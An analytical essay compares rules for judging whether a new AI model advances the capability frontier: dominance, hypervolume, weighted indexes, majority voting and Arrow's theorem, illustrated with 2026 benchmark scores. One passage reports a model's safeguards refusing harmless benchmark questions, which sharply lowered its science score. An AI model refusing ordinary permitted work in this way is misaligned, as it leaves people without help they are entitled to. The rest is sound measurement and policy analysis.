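Some Pareto-optimal models cannot get the highest weighted score under any weights. Vicuna is one of them. The average of GPT-3.5's and Llama-2's scores is higher than Vicuna's score on all eight characteristics, so at least one of those two models has a higher weighted score than Vicuna whatever the weights. RedPajama could win, but only under odd weights, such as 95% on fairness and 5% on robustness to misleading examples.

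Vicuna could still be the right choice for some users. A weighted score lets a high result on one quality make up for a low result on another, but some users have minimum requirements instead. Vicuna is the only one of the eight models that scores at least 80 on fairness and at least 52 on adversarial robustness, so a user who needed both would have to pick it. The non-dominated rule keeps such models on the frontier, but it also keeps nearly every other model there.

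### The leading models of autumn 2026

Companies do sometimes publish tables in which one model dominates the others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it compared the model with Fable 5, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on seven benchmarks. Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 led on all seven. If the four models had been equally good and their scores independent, the chance of Fable 5.1 doing so would have been 1 in 16,384. The obvious explanation is that Fable 5.1 was a better model in general, but Anthropic also chose the benchmarks, and two of the three rivals were its own older models.

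Adding a row for HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work, would have changed the verdict. Fable 5.1 scored 56.6, according to figures from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra that the software company Vellum reproduced. That was below GPT-5.6 Sol, at 60.5, and Fable 5.1's own predecessor, Anthropic's Fable 5, at 60.9.

GPT-6 Astra itself came close to dominating Fable 5.1. These are five of the benchmarks on which eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* and Vellum give scores for both models:

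| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0 | 93.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 64.6 | 52.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many fields) | 57.2 | 65.0 |

Astra is ahead on four of the five, but it loses on Humanity's Last Exam, so it doesn't dominate Fable 5.1. Both models are non-dominated. OpenAI called Astra state-of-the-art in six areas in its launch announcement, including computer use, cybersecurity and science. Each of these claims is about a single dimension. Vellum notes that the announcement's text doesn't mention the exam.

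Astra is a case against using the dominance rule as a trigger for caution. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, yet it wouldn't have advanced the frontier under this rule, because a rival was better at answering exam questions. A company bound by the rule could also avoid triggering it by leaving one weakness in each model.

Two months later the leaders had changed, but still no model dominated all the others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, they scored 69.9, 65.5 and 61.2. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, they scored 51.4, 41.4 and 53.9. Fable 5.2 dominates Astra on these two benchmarks, and it also beat Astra by 64.9 to 29.8 on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated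 robot. But Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 2.5 points on AutomationBench, so Fable 5.2 fails the dominance rule. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own table includes this result.

A lead of 2.5 points is weak grounds for a verdict. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6 on Terminal-Bench-Science in OpenAI's September table and 68.1 in the November figures in the Hindustan Times. Since the two published scores for the same model differ by 3.5 points, a 2.5-point lead may depend on who ran the test and how.

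How testers score refusals can matter far more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Safeguards like these can block harmless test questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI had another Claude model answer the questions that the earlier Fable 5 refused, the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18, the second best. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56 and Fable 5 fell to 94th place. The overall Vals score barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92. One low score like this can have little effect on an average, but under the dominance rule it can stop a model from beating a rival that it outscores on every other test.

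The newest models don't seem to be heading towards dominance either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 11 domains they consider most valuable for frontier AI, including chip design, biology, law and AI research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks, or about 19 per domain, so the score of a model that solves half the tasks in a domain has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Even a model that really was the best in all 11 domains would probably score below a rival in at least one, unless its leads were very large.

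### Measuring how far the surface moved

N and the all-rounder with 75, 70, 40 and 60 both pass the non-dominated rule, although N raises two of the best scores and the all-rounder raises none. Hypervolume is one way to measure this difference. One picks a reference point, such as zero on every dimension, and each model covers a box containing every profile between that point and its own scores. With two dimensions, the box is a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total size of the region the boxes cover, counting overlaps once. *Into the Void* (2025), which calls this quantity the Pareto dominance area, uses it to track a search for better configurations. The covered region grows as users find and verify them.

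P's box has a volume of 80 × 60 × 50 × 70, or 16.8 million, and Q's has a volume of 18.9 million. They overlap by 13.2 million, so together they cover about 22.5 million of the 100 million possible. Adding N raises this by 19%, to 26.8 million. Adding the all-rounder instead raises it by only 0.5%, to 22.6 million. A rule that required the hypervolume to grow by at least 5% would count N and exclude the all-rounder, without explicit weights for coding or vision.

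These percentages depend on the reference point. If testers measured from 40 on every dimension, perhaps because older models already score 40, N would increase the hypervolume by 95% instead of 19%. The best computer-use score before N was 50, only 10 points above the new reference point, while N's 60 is 20 points above it.

A reference point of zero also penalizes specialists. The go program scores 0 on everything except go, so its box has no volume and adds nothing to the hypervolume. A system that could only hack would also add nothing, which makes hypervolume a poor warning of danger from a single capability.

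Changing the units of a dimension is harmless in itself. If testers reported maths in marks out of 42 instead of percentages, every volume would shrink by the same factor and the percentage increases would stay the same. But a scale that stretches some parts of the range more than others can change which model adds more. Take only the coding and maths scores of P (80 and 60) and Q (70 and 75), and suppose that one new model scores 90 and 60 while another scores 70 and 85. With zero as the reference point, the first adds an area of 600 and the second adds 700. A tester could reasonably argue that going from 80 to 90 is the bigger achievement, because it halves the failures, and so convert both scores to successes per failure. A score of 80 then becomes 4 and a score of 90 becomes 9. On this scale the first model adds 7.5 and the second adds about 6.2, so their order reverses. The choice of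 scale therefore affects the ranking much as weights on coding and maths would, even though the tester never assigned any.

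## Exceeding a weighted index

With a weighted index, the tester decides openly how much each capability counts. Each capability dimension *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. A model with score profile *x* then has the combined score

*I*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₖxₖ*.

Under the weighted-index rule, the model advances the frontier if *I*(*x*) > *I*(*y*) for every rival *y* in the comparison set.

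With equal weights, N came first with 68.75, ahead of Q on 67.5 and P on 65. If the tester instead puts 40% each on maths and vision, and 10% each on coding and computer use, Q's score becomes 0.1 × 70 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.1 × 45 + 0.4 × 80, which is 73.5. N then scores 67.4 and P scores 65, so Q takes the lead although none of the test results changed.

If maths and vision have the same weight as each other, and so do coding and computer use, N leads as long as maths and vision together get less than about 55% of the total weight. Someone who thinks they deserve 50% will conclude that N advances the frontier, while someone who thinks they deserve 60% will conclude that it doesn't, and neither has necessarily made a mistake.

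### Weights that a tester chooses

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index. In version 4.3, introduced in September 2026, agentic work and general ability counted for 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning for 20% each. Each category contains several benchmarks with their own weights. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line, had a weight of 10%, so a 10-point gain on it would add 1 point to a model's index score.

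A benchmark can get more weight because its results are more trustworthy, not only because the capability it measures is important. In the same revision, Artificial Analysis raised the share of benchmarks with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%, since developers find it harder to game a test they can't see.

Any capability that the index leaves out has a weight of zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index consists mainly of tests in English text, although some include images, and the company measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. A new model could therefore be far better than every rival at understanding speech without scoring any higher on the index.

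### Weights that come from the results

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a statistical method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is from the same collection of scores, so nobody has to decide how much maths should count compared with coding. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* and apply it to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks.

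They assume that each model *m* has a single capability *θₘ*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *α_b*. The slope measures how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. The expected score is

*σ*(*α_b*(*θₘ* − *D_b*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*).

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model should score close to 0%, or whatever it could get by guessing, and a much stronger one close to 100%.

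The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other results connect them. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 1, and three models called R, S and T:

1. R scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Call both of them 0.
2. S scores 88% on the easy benchmark. Since *σ*(2) is about 0.88, S has a capability of 2.
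3. S scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 2.
4. T scores 73% on the hard benchmark. Since *σ*(1) is about 0.73, T is 1 unit above its difficulty and has a capability of 3.

T is therefore 3 units more capable than R, although R has no score on the hard test and T has none on the easy one. Real scores are less consistent than this, and the slopes are also unknown, so Epoch looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

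Some benchmarks still affect the result more than others. With a slope of 1, a model that goes from 0 to 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty should improve its score from 50% to 73%. Going from 3 to 4 units above should improve it only from 95% to 98%, which is harder to distinguish from noise. So the most useful benchmarks for comparing the newest models are hard ones they can partly solve.

The resulting capability values have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch shifts and stretches them to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, score 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 score 150. There is no maximum score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score.

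Specialised models may score low, as Epoch acknowledges, because one number has to fit all of a model's results. Suppose a model takes four benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. It scores 95% on one and 12% on the other three. The first score alone would imply a capability of about 3, and each of the others about −2. The best single value is about −0.7, which predicts the model's average score of 33%. A model that scores 50% on all four gets 0, so it ranks higher, even though it is much worse on the specialist's best benchmark.

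### Two indexes, two leaders

In August 2026, the two indexes had different models in first place. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63. The Italian site Noze reproduced scores of 63.1 for Opus 5 and 62.1 for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Fable 5. But a table that Epoch AI published in September had Fable 5 ahead, 162.48 to 161.59.

Anthropic made both models, so the disagreement didn't affect which company led. It would have mattered under a rule that also compares a new model with its developer's earlier models. Under such a rule, Opus 5, released in July about six weeks after Fable 5, would have advanced the frontier on one index but not the other.

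Fable 5 itself had become the leader on the ECI in June by a single point. ProPakistani reported a score of 161, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and a rank of first out of 198 models. In Epoch's September table, the scores with their 90% intervals were:

- Claude Fable 5: 162.48 (159.33 to 165.76)
- GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.71 (158.95 to 164.88)

The intervals overlap almost completely. If the errors in the two scores were independent and followed a bell curve, there would be about a 61% chance that Fable 5 was the more capable model in the ECI's sense. The errors probably aren't independent, since many of the same benchmarks feed into both scores, but a lead this small is still weak evidence. Fable 5 nevertheless advanced the frontier under a strict reading of the weighted-index rule.

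A margin of two standard errors would have been about 5 points here. Epoch estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model would need to lead by four to five months of progress to count as an advance.

Fable 5's lead looked much clearer on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that Anthropic was nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model. Those points are not the same size as ECI points, so this doesn't show that the lead was five times as large. The score also wasn't entirely Fable 5's own, because The Decoder reports that safety filters passed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

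### When the index changes

Testers have to revise their indexes because models eventually get nearly everything right on the older benchmarks. VentureBeat reported that the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index. Suppose a company had promised to delay releasing any model that beat the highest index score so far. If it compared version 4.0 scores with the old record of 73, it could release several better models before the promise applied again.

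The obvious remedy is to score all the models again on the new version. Raschka (2026), who lists index scores in an online gallery of models, avoids mixing versions by recording a model's score as missing if it has none on the current version, even if it had one on the previous version. Rescoring can change the models' order, however. The older scores below are those Noze reproduced, and the newer ones come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3.

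| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

Astra's score fell by about 8 points, while the other models' scores fell by 12 to 14, so Astra went from fourth place to a tie for first. If Opus 5 had been the best rival at the time, Astra would have advanced the frontier under version 4.3 but not under version 4.1.1.

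About 1 point of Astra's 2-point lead came from the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%. Astra scored 59.1 on it, and Opus 5 scored 49.0. Astra also had the highest score on AutomationBench, which replaced an older test of banking tasks.

The weights had also changed, with 39% of the total moving from one benchmark to another in about three months. Version 4.1, from June, gave 20% to GDPval, a test of office work, and 14% to the banking tasks. By version 4.3, GDPval had only 10%, and two benchmarks that were not in the June version, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, had 25% between them. Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for its revisions, such as making the tests harder and closer to real work, but its decisions would have changed the obligations of any company whose obligations depended on the index.

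The next major revision, version 5, weighted knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. On an index with those categories, Artificial Analysis scores Astra at 57. So Astra's score went from 61 to 53 and then to 57, although OpenAI hadn't changed the model.

A promise could avoid this by naming one version and keeping it. But as the best models approach that version's maximum score, the index will stop distinguishing between them. The ECI handles new benchmarks better, because results from models tested on both new and older benchmarks place the new ones on the existing scale.

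A model's Epoch score can still change slightly when other models get new results, because Epoch fits all the data together. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.55, with an interval of 152.30 to 163.09, in an Epoch AI table from August 2026. In the September table, it scored 154.98, with a much narrower interval of 153.30 to 156.55. That drop of 0.57 points is small, but the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro was less than 1 point.

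### One threshold, and what it can miss

An index has practical advantages as a trigger for a promise or a law. Any two models can be compared by their scores, so it is always clear whether one exceeds the other, and a company can't avoid the trigger by leaving one weakness in each model. A small lead in an obscure field also counts for little. With 19 equally weighted dimensions, a 10-point lead on one of them adds only about half a point to the combined score.

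Averaging also reduces noise. If the gap between two models has a standard error of 2.5 points on each of ten benchmarks, and the errors are independent, the average gap has a standard error of only about 0.8 points. Adding benchmarks makes a comparison on the index more precise, whereas under the any-dimension rule it creates more chances of a false lead.

An index can also help show how fast the field is moving. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months. That would help a government tell whether AI systems had begun to speed up AI research.

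Averaging can also hide a dangerous lead. Suppose testers add hacking as a fifth dimension, on which P, Q and N each score 50. A new model, H, scores 100 on hacking but only 60, 55, 40 and 60 on coding, maths, computer use and vision. With equal weights, N averages 65, Q 64, H 63 and P 62, so H comes third despite scoring twice as high as any other model on hacking. For H to come first, hacking would need more than about 23% of the total weight, with the rest split equally among the other four dimensions.

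This can happen without the developer intending it. A specialised model like GPT-6 Cyber may be the most dangerous in the world without being the best on average.

Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help with this problem. It scales them to match the general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well on maths as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The cyber index includes many benchmarks that aren't part of the general index, so a model can improve greatly on those without its general score rising.

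A rule could count a lead on either the general index or the cyber index. This would catch H, but it would be the any-dimension rule again, limited to two dimensions.

Developers can also train a model to do well on the particular benchmarks in an index, so its score overstates how capable it is. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, tend to do this more aggressively. Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch tries to limit the effect of this by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which report unfavorable scores as well as favorable ones.

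### What a point is worth

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that we can often tell that one model is more capable than another, but not by how much. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30°C to 40°C, but nobody has a scale like this for AI capability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

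Epoch describes the ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay traces this to the S-shaped curve, under which a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 is worth one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two. Other curves can fit the scores just as well but imply different distances between models. The equal steps between IQ scores likewise come from a decision to make the scores follow a bell curve.

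For many purposes the choice of curve makes little difference. The author finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks, and accepts that other curves would give much the same broad picture. The larger worry is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. If progress slows and designers respond with benchmarks that are only slightly harder but distinguish more finely between models, scores on each new benchmark might rise as quickly as before. The ECI can detect the slowdown only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, benchmark scores can show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

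This seems to matter little for deciding whether a model advances the frontier, because the weighted-index rule depends only on whether one score is higher than another. It matters more if a model must lead by a margin of 5 points, since that requirement assumes 5 points is a meaningful amount. Limits on the speed of progress have the same problem. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Steady progress on the ECI is therefore exponential growth in the time horizon, and a law that allowed equal steps each year on one scale would allow very unequal steps on the other.

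But the objection also affects the order of models when an index averages different capabilities. If a tester again converts the scores of P, Q and N into successes per failure, with 80% becoming 4, the models keep their ranking on every dimension and the weights stay equal. But Q now averages 2.54 and N averages 2.51, so Q takes the lead. A 12-point advantage in vision, 80 to 68, counts for more on the new scale because it is near the top of the range. Equal weights therefore don't determine the order of the models until the units are chosen too.

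### Rankings, majorities and Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid choosing units is to ignore the sizes of the differences. Each benchmark then acts like a voter who ranks the models from best to worst, and one model beats another if more benchmarks rank it higher. This works well for two models, but with three it can go wrong. Suppose models A, B and C have these scores:

| Benchmark | A | B | C | Ranking |
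|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 70 | 50 | A, B, C |
| Maths | 50 | 80 | 60 | B, C, A |
| Vision | 65 | 60 | 75 | C, A, B |

If model A beats model B on coding and vision, B beats C on coding and maths, and C beats A on maths and vision, then each model loses to another on two of the three capabilities, so no model is the best by majority.

Suppose a model advances the frontier if it beats the current leader on most benchmarks. A company could then make three advances under this rule and end up with the model it started with. If A is the leader, C is an advance on A, B is an advance on C, and the company could then bring back A, which is an advance on B.

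Such cycles occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of formal logic, with accuracy, speed and length of output as the three voters. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and wrote shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and wrote shorter answers. The paper reports at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects examined, using combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures.

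In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. In terms of benchmarks, his theorem concerns methods that turn several rankings of models into one overall ranking. He considered five conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result ranks every pair of models (ties are allowed) and contains no cycles.
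- **Weak Pareto:** if every benchmark ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single benchmark always decides the result.

With at least three models and two benchmarks, no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each benchmark. It always produces a ranking but violates independence.

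If a frontier rule violates independence, a weak new model can change which of two stronger ones is ahead. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on a history test by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

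In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) propose eight voting rules for benchmarks and show that the choice of rule can change the ranking. They applied five of the rules to published results on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. All five put the same system first on GLUE as the ordinary average did, but three of them put a different system first on SuperGLUE than the average did. Some rules also raised the human baseline, the score of people who took the same tests, by as many as 13 places on GLUE.

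Rofin and colleagues also tested independence by starting with two random systems and adding others one by one. On GLUE, the additions changed the order of the existing systems about 8 times on average under the Borda count. This never happened when systems were ranked by average score, because adding a system doesn't change the other systems' averages.

### Why averages escape the theorem

Averages avoid Arrow's conclusion because they use the size of the differences between scores, which rankings leave out. In the example with the cycle, B averages 70, A 68.3 and C 61.7, which puts them in a clear order. A leads B by 20 points on coding and 5 on vision, but B leads A by 30 on maths, more than A's two leads combined.

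Suppose B had scored 60 on coding instead of 70. Every benchmark would still rank the models in the same order, but B's average would fall to 66.7 and A would take the lead. Arrow's version of independence rules this out, because it requires the overall order of A and B to depend only on which of them each benchmark ranks higher. Someone who thinks the size of a lead is relevant will see no reason to accept that restriction.

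Using a weighted index here means assuming that 30 points on maths are worth more than 20 on coding and 5 on vision. Rofin and colleagues doubt that this kind of comparison is always possible, especially between measures as different as accuracy and computing cost. They also question whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another.

The ECI lets us compare points on different benchmarks by converting them into units of capability. But the conversion assumes that one underlying capability explains all the scores, an assumption that Ho and colleagues themselves call over-simplified.

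The meaning of "more capable than" also doesn't settle how much maths should count relative to coding. Someone who knows all the scores of N and Q might reasonably say that neither is more capable and that they aren't equally capable either, as with the sprinter and the long jumper. A weighted index still gives an answer, but it depends partly on a decision about what to value.

### When majorities produce an order

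Arrow's theorem requires a method to work for every combination of rankings, including combinations that never occur. Gordienko and colleagues drop this requirement and look for patterns in the rankings that rule out majority cycles. They prove that majority voting satisfies Arrow's other four conditions if the rankings have any one of these patterns:

- **Single-peaked:** one can arrange the models in a line so that each benchmark has a favourite, and models rank lower the further they are from it on either side.
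- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each benchmark ranks one group entirely above the other, though not necessarily the same one.
- **Distance-restricted to degree 1:** any two benchmarks disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

For the first two patterns, which economists have studied since the 1940s and 1960s, the number of benchmarks must also be odd.

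A test on human ageing illustrates the first pattern. GPT-4 Preview was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. Each measure favoured a different model, as in the formal logic example. But the earlier GPT-4 came second on both accuracy and speed, so one can place it between the other two on the line. It beat each of them on two of the three measures, so there was no cycle.

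Gordienko and colleagues then checked how common these patterns are, using 22 language models with results in the same 57 subjects. They formed 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures, which gave 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three patterns held in every subject. The patterns are sufficient to rule out cycles in the majorities, but not necessary. Taking each subject separately, majorities produced a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

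The figure is high largely because four of the six measures were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy, which naturally tend to agree. Majorities always produced a consistent ranking with three accuracy measures, but did so 80.84% of the time with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. Scores on coding, maths and other capabilities tend to rise together, so majorities across them may also produce fairly consistent rankings, but the tests here mostly concern trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency.

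The patterns were much rarer on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 4 of the 80 datasets had one of them, although 40 produced a consistent ranking. On another 21, the full ranking contained a cycle or was otherwise inconsistent, but one model still beat all the others. Applying a frontier rule requires knowing only which model is first, so majorities would have given an answer on 61 datasets.

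For the remaining 19 datasets, Gordienko and colleagues suggest taking the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. This gave a shortlist on 18 of them. They recommend choosing from the shortlist according to what the user cares about most, such as accuracy. A company that had promised to wait after advancing the frontier would also have to decide whether joining the shortlist counts as an advance.

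## When the rules agree and how far capabilities move together

A model that beats every rival on every capability dimension also has the highest weighted score, whatever the weights. The choice of rule then doesn't matter. How often such cases arise depends partly on the logic of the rules and partly on how closely the capabilities of real models move together.

### From the strictest claim to the loosest

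Consider four claims about a new model, each weaker than the one before:

1. It leads on every dimension.
2. It leads on at least one dimension.
3. It has the highest combined score under some set of weights.
4. No rival is at least as good on every dimension.

The first claim implies the second. The second implies the third because, if the model leads on at least one dimension, it has the highest combined score when a tester puts all the weight on that dimension. The third implies the fourth because a rival at least as good on every dimension would have at least as high a combined score under any weights.

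Leading on every dimension is also equivalent to coming first under every set of weights. A model that is ahead on every dimension has the highest weighted score however the weights are set. Conversely, a model that comes first under every set of weights must come first when all the weight is on coding, or all on maths, and so on. The dominance rule is slightly looser because it allows ties. A model passes it exactly when it comes first under every set of weights that gives each dimension some weight.

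None of the implications works in reverse. Suppose two rivals score 90 and 40 on coding and maths, and 40 and 90:

| New model (coding, maths) | Leads on both | Leads on at least one | First under some weights | Non-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 95, 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70, 70 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 55, 55 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 35, 35 | No | No | No | No |

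The model with 70 on both tests leads on neither, but with equal weights it beats both rivals by 70 to 65. It stays first as long as coding gets between 40% and 60% of the weight. The model with 55 on both is non-dominated because each rival is worse than it at something, but it can't come first under any weights. The two rivals' weighted scores average 65 whatever the weights, so at least one of them has 65 or more, while this model has 55.

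A model can come first under some weights if and only if no blend of its rivals' scores matches or beats it on every dimension. An equal blend of the two rivals scores 65 on both tests, so the model with 55 can't come first under any weights. For the same reason, Vicuna could never come first in the trustworthiness data.

The third claim is about *some* set of weights, but a real index has particular ones. If an index gives every dimension positive weight, a model that passes the dominance rule comes first on the index, and a model that comes first on the index is non-dominated. But neither the index nor the any-dimension rule implies the other. With equal weights, the model with 95 and 10 leads at coding but not on the index, while the model with 70 and 70 leads on the index but not at coding.

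### When one model is ahead at everything

Suppose the models ranked in the same order on every dimension, without ties. The top model would pass all four rules because it would be first on every dimension, and every other model would fail all four because it would trail the top model on every dimension. It would then make no practical difference which rule a company had promised to follow.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when Artificial Analysis had eight indexes for different kinds of work, including coding, law and medicine. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Fable 5 came first on all eight. If each index counts as a dimension, Fable 5 advanced the frontier under every rule. Claude Opus 4.8 came second on six indexes and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the other two, so without Fable 5, each would have led on some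 indexes and the rules would have disagreed.

Real capabilities aren't perfectly correlated, but we can calculate how often the rules would agree at different levels of correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Suppose a tester compares two randomly chosen models on several dimensions. If one dominates the other, all the rules agree about which is ahead. Otherwise, each leads on at least one dimension, so the newer model passes the any-dimension rule and fails the dominance rule.

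The chances below assume that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of dimensions has the same correlation.

| Number of dimensions | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 77% |
| 4 | 13% | 40% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 40% |
| 19 | under 0.01% | 10% | 31% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the rules agree about a pair of models is exactly 2/(*k* + 1) for *k* dimensions. Correlation makes agreement far more common. But with 19 dimensions, the rules still disagree about most pairs even at a correlation of 0.75, which is high.

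### How strongly benchmark scores correlate

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other tests. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. One passage of Epoch's analysis swaps these two figures, but its summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give 0.79 for the same category. So a model's rank on a maths test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

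Some of these correlations rest on very little data, since Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Another way to study the scores is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If *k* benchmarks all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the first component captures a share of

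(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

With ten benchmarks, that would be 10% if they were unrelated and 73% if they all had a correlation of 0.7.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation in the data behind Epoch's general index, the ECI. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The main benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size on the first component, so it looks like general capability.

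The second component was only borderline significant, meaning it was barely larger than one would expect in random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

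Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated them from the five most similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are. But later results partly confirm the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude's scores on the general ECI with its scores on Epoch's software and maths indexes. Most generations of Claude did better at software than expected from their general scores. Claude's weakness at maths may be disappearing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had maths scores within a point of their general ones.

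Other studies have found that the first component or factor accounts for more of the variation. (Factor analysis is a similar method that covers only the variation the benchmarks share.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the first component accounts for 79% of the variation across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Some of those configurations are the same model with different reasoning settings.

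The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Epoch's data included video, computer use and a factory-building game, while both of the other studies used Artificial Analysis' results, which come mostly from text. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that no analysis of scores can detect a capability that the benchmarks don't test, or one on which the models hardly differ. The *ADELE technical blog* likewise attributes conflicting results in earlier studies (one found three factors, another only one) to the choice of tests and models. A figure like 79% therefore describes a particular set of benchmarks and models, and would probably fall if someone added tests of speech or robotics.

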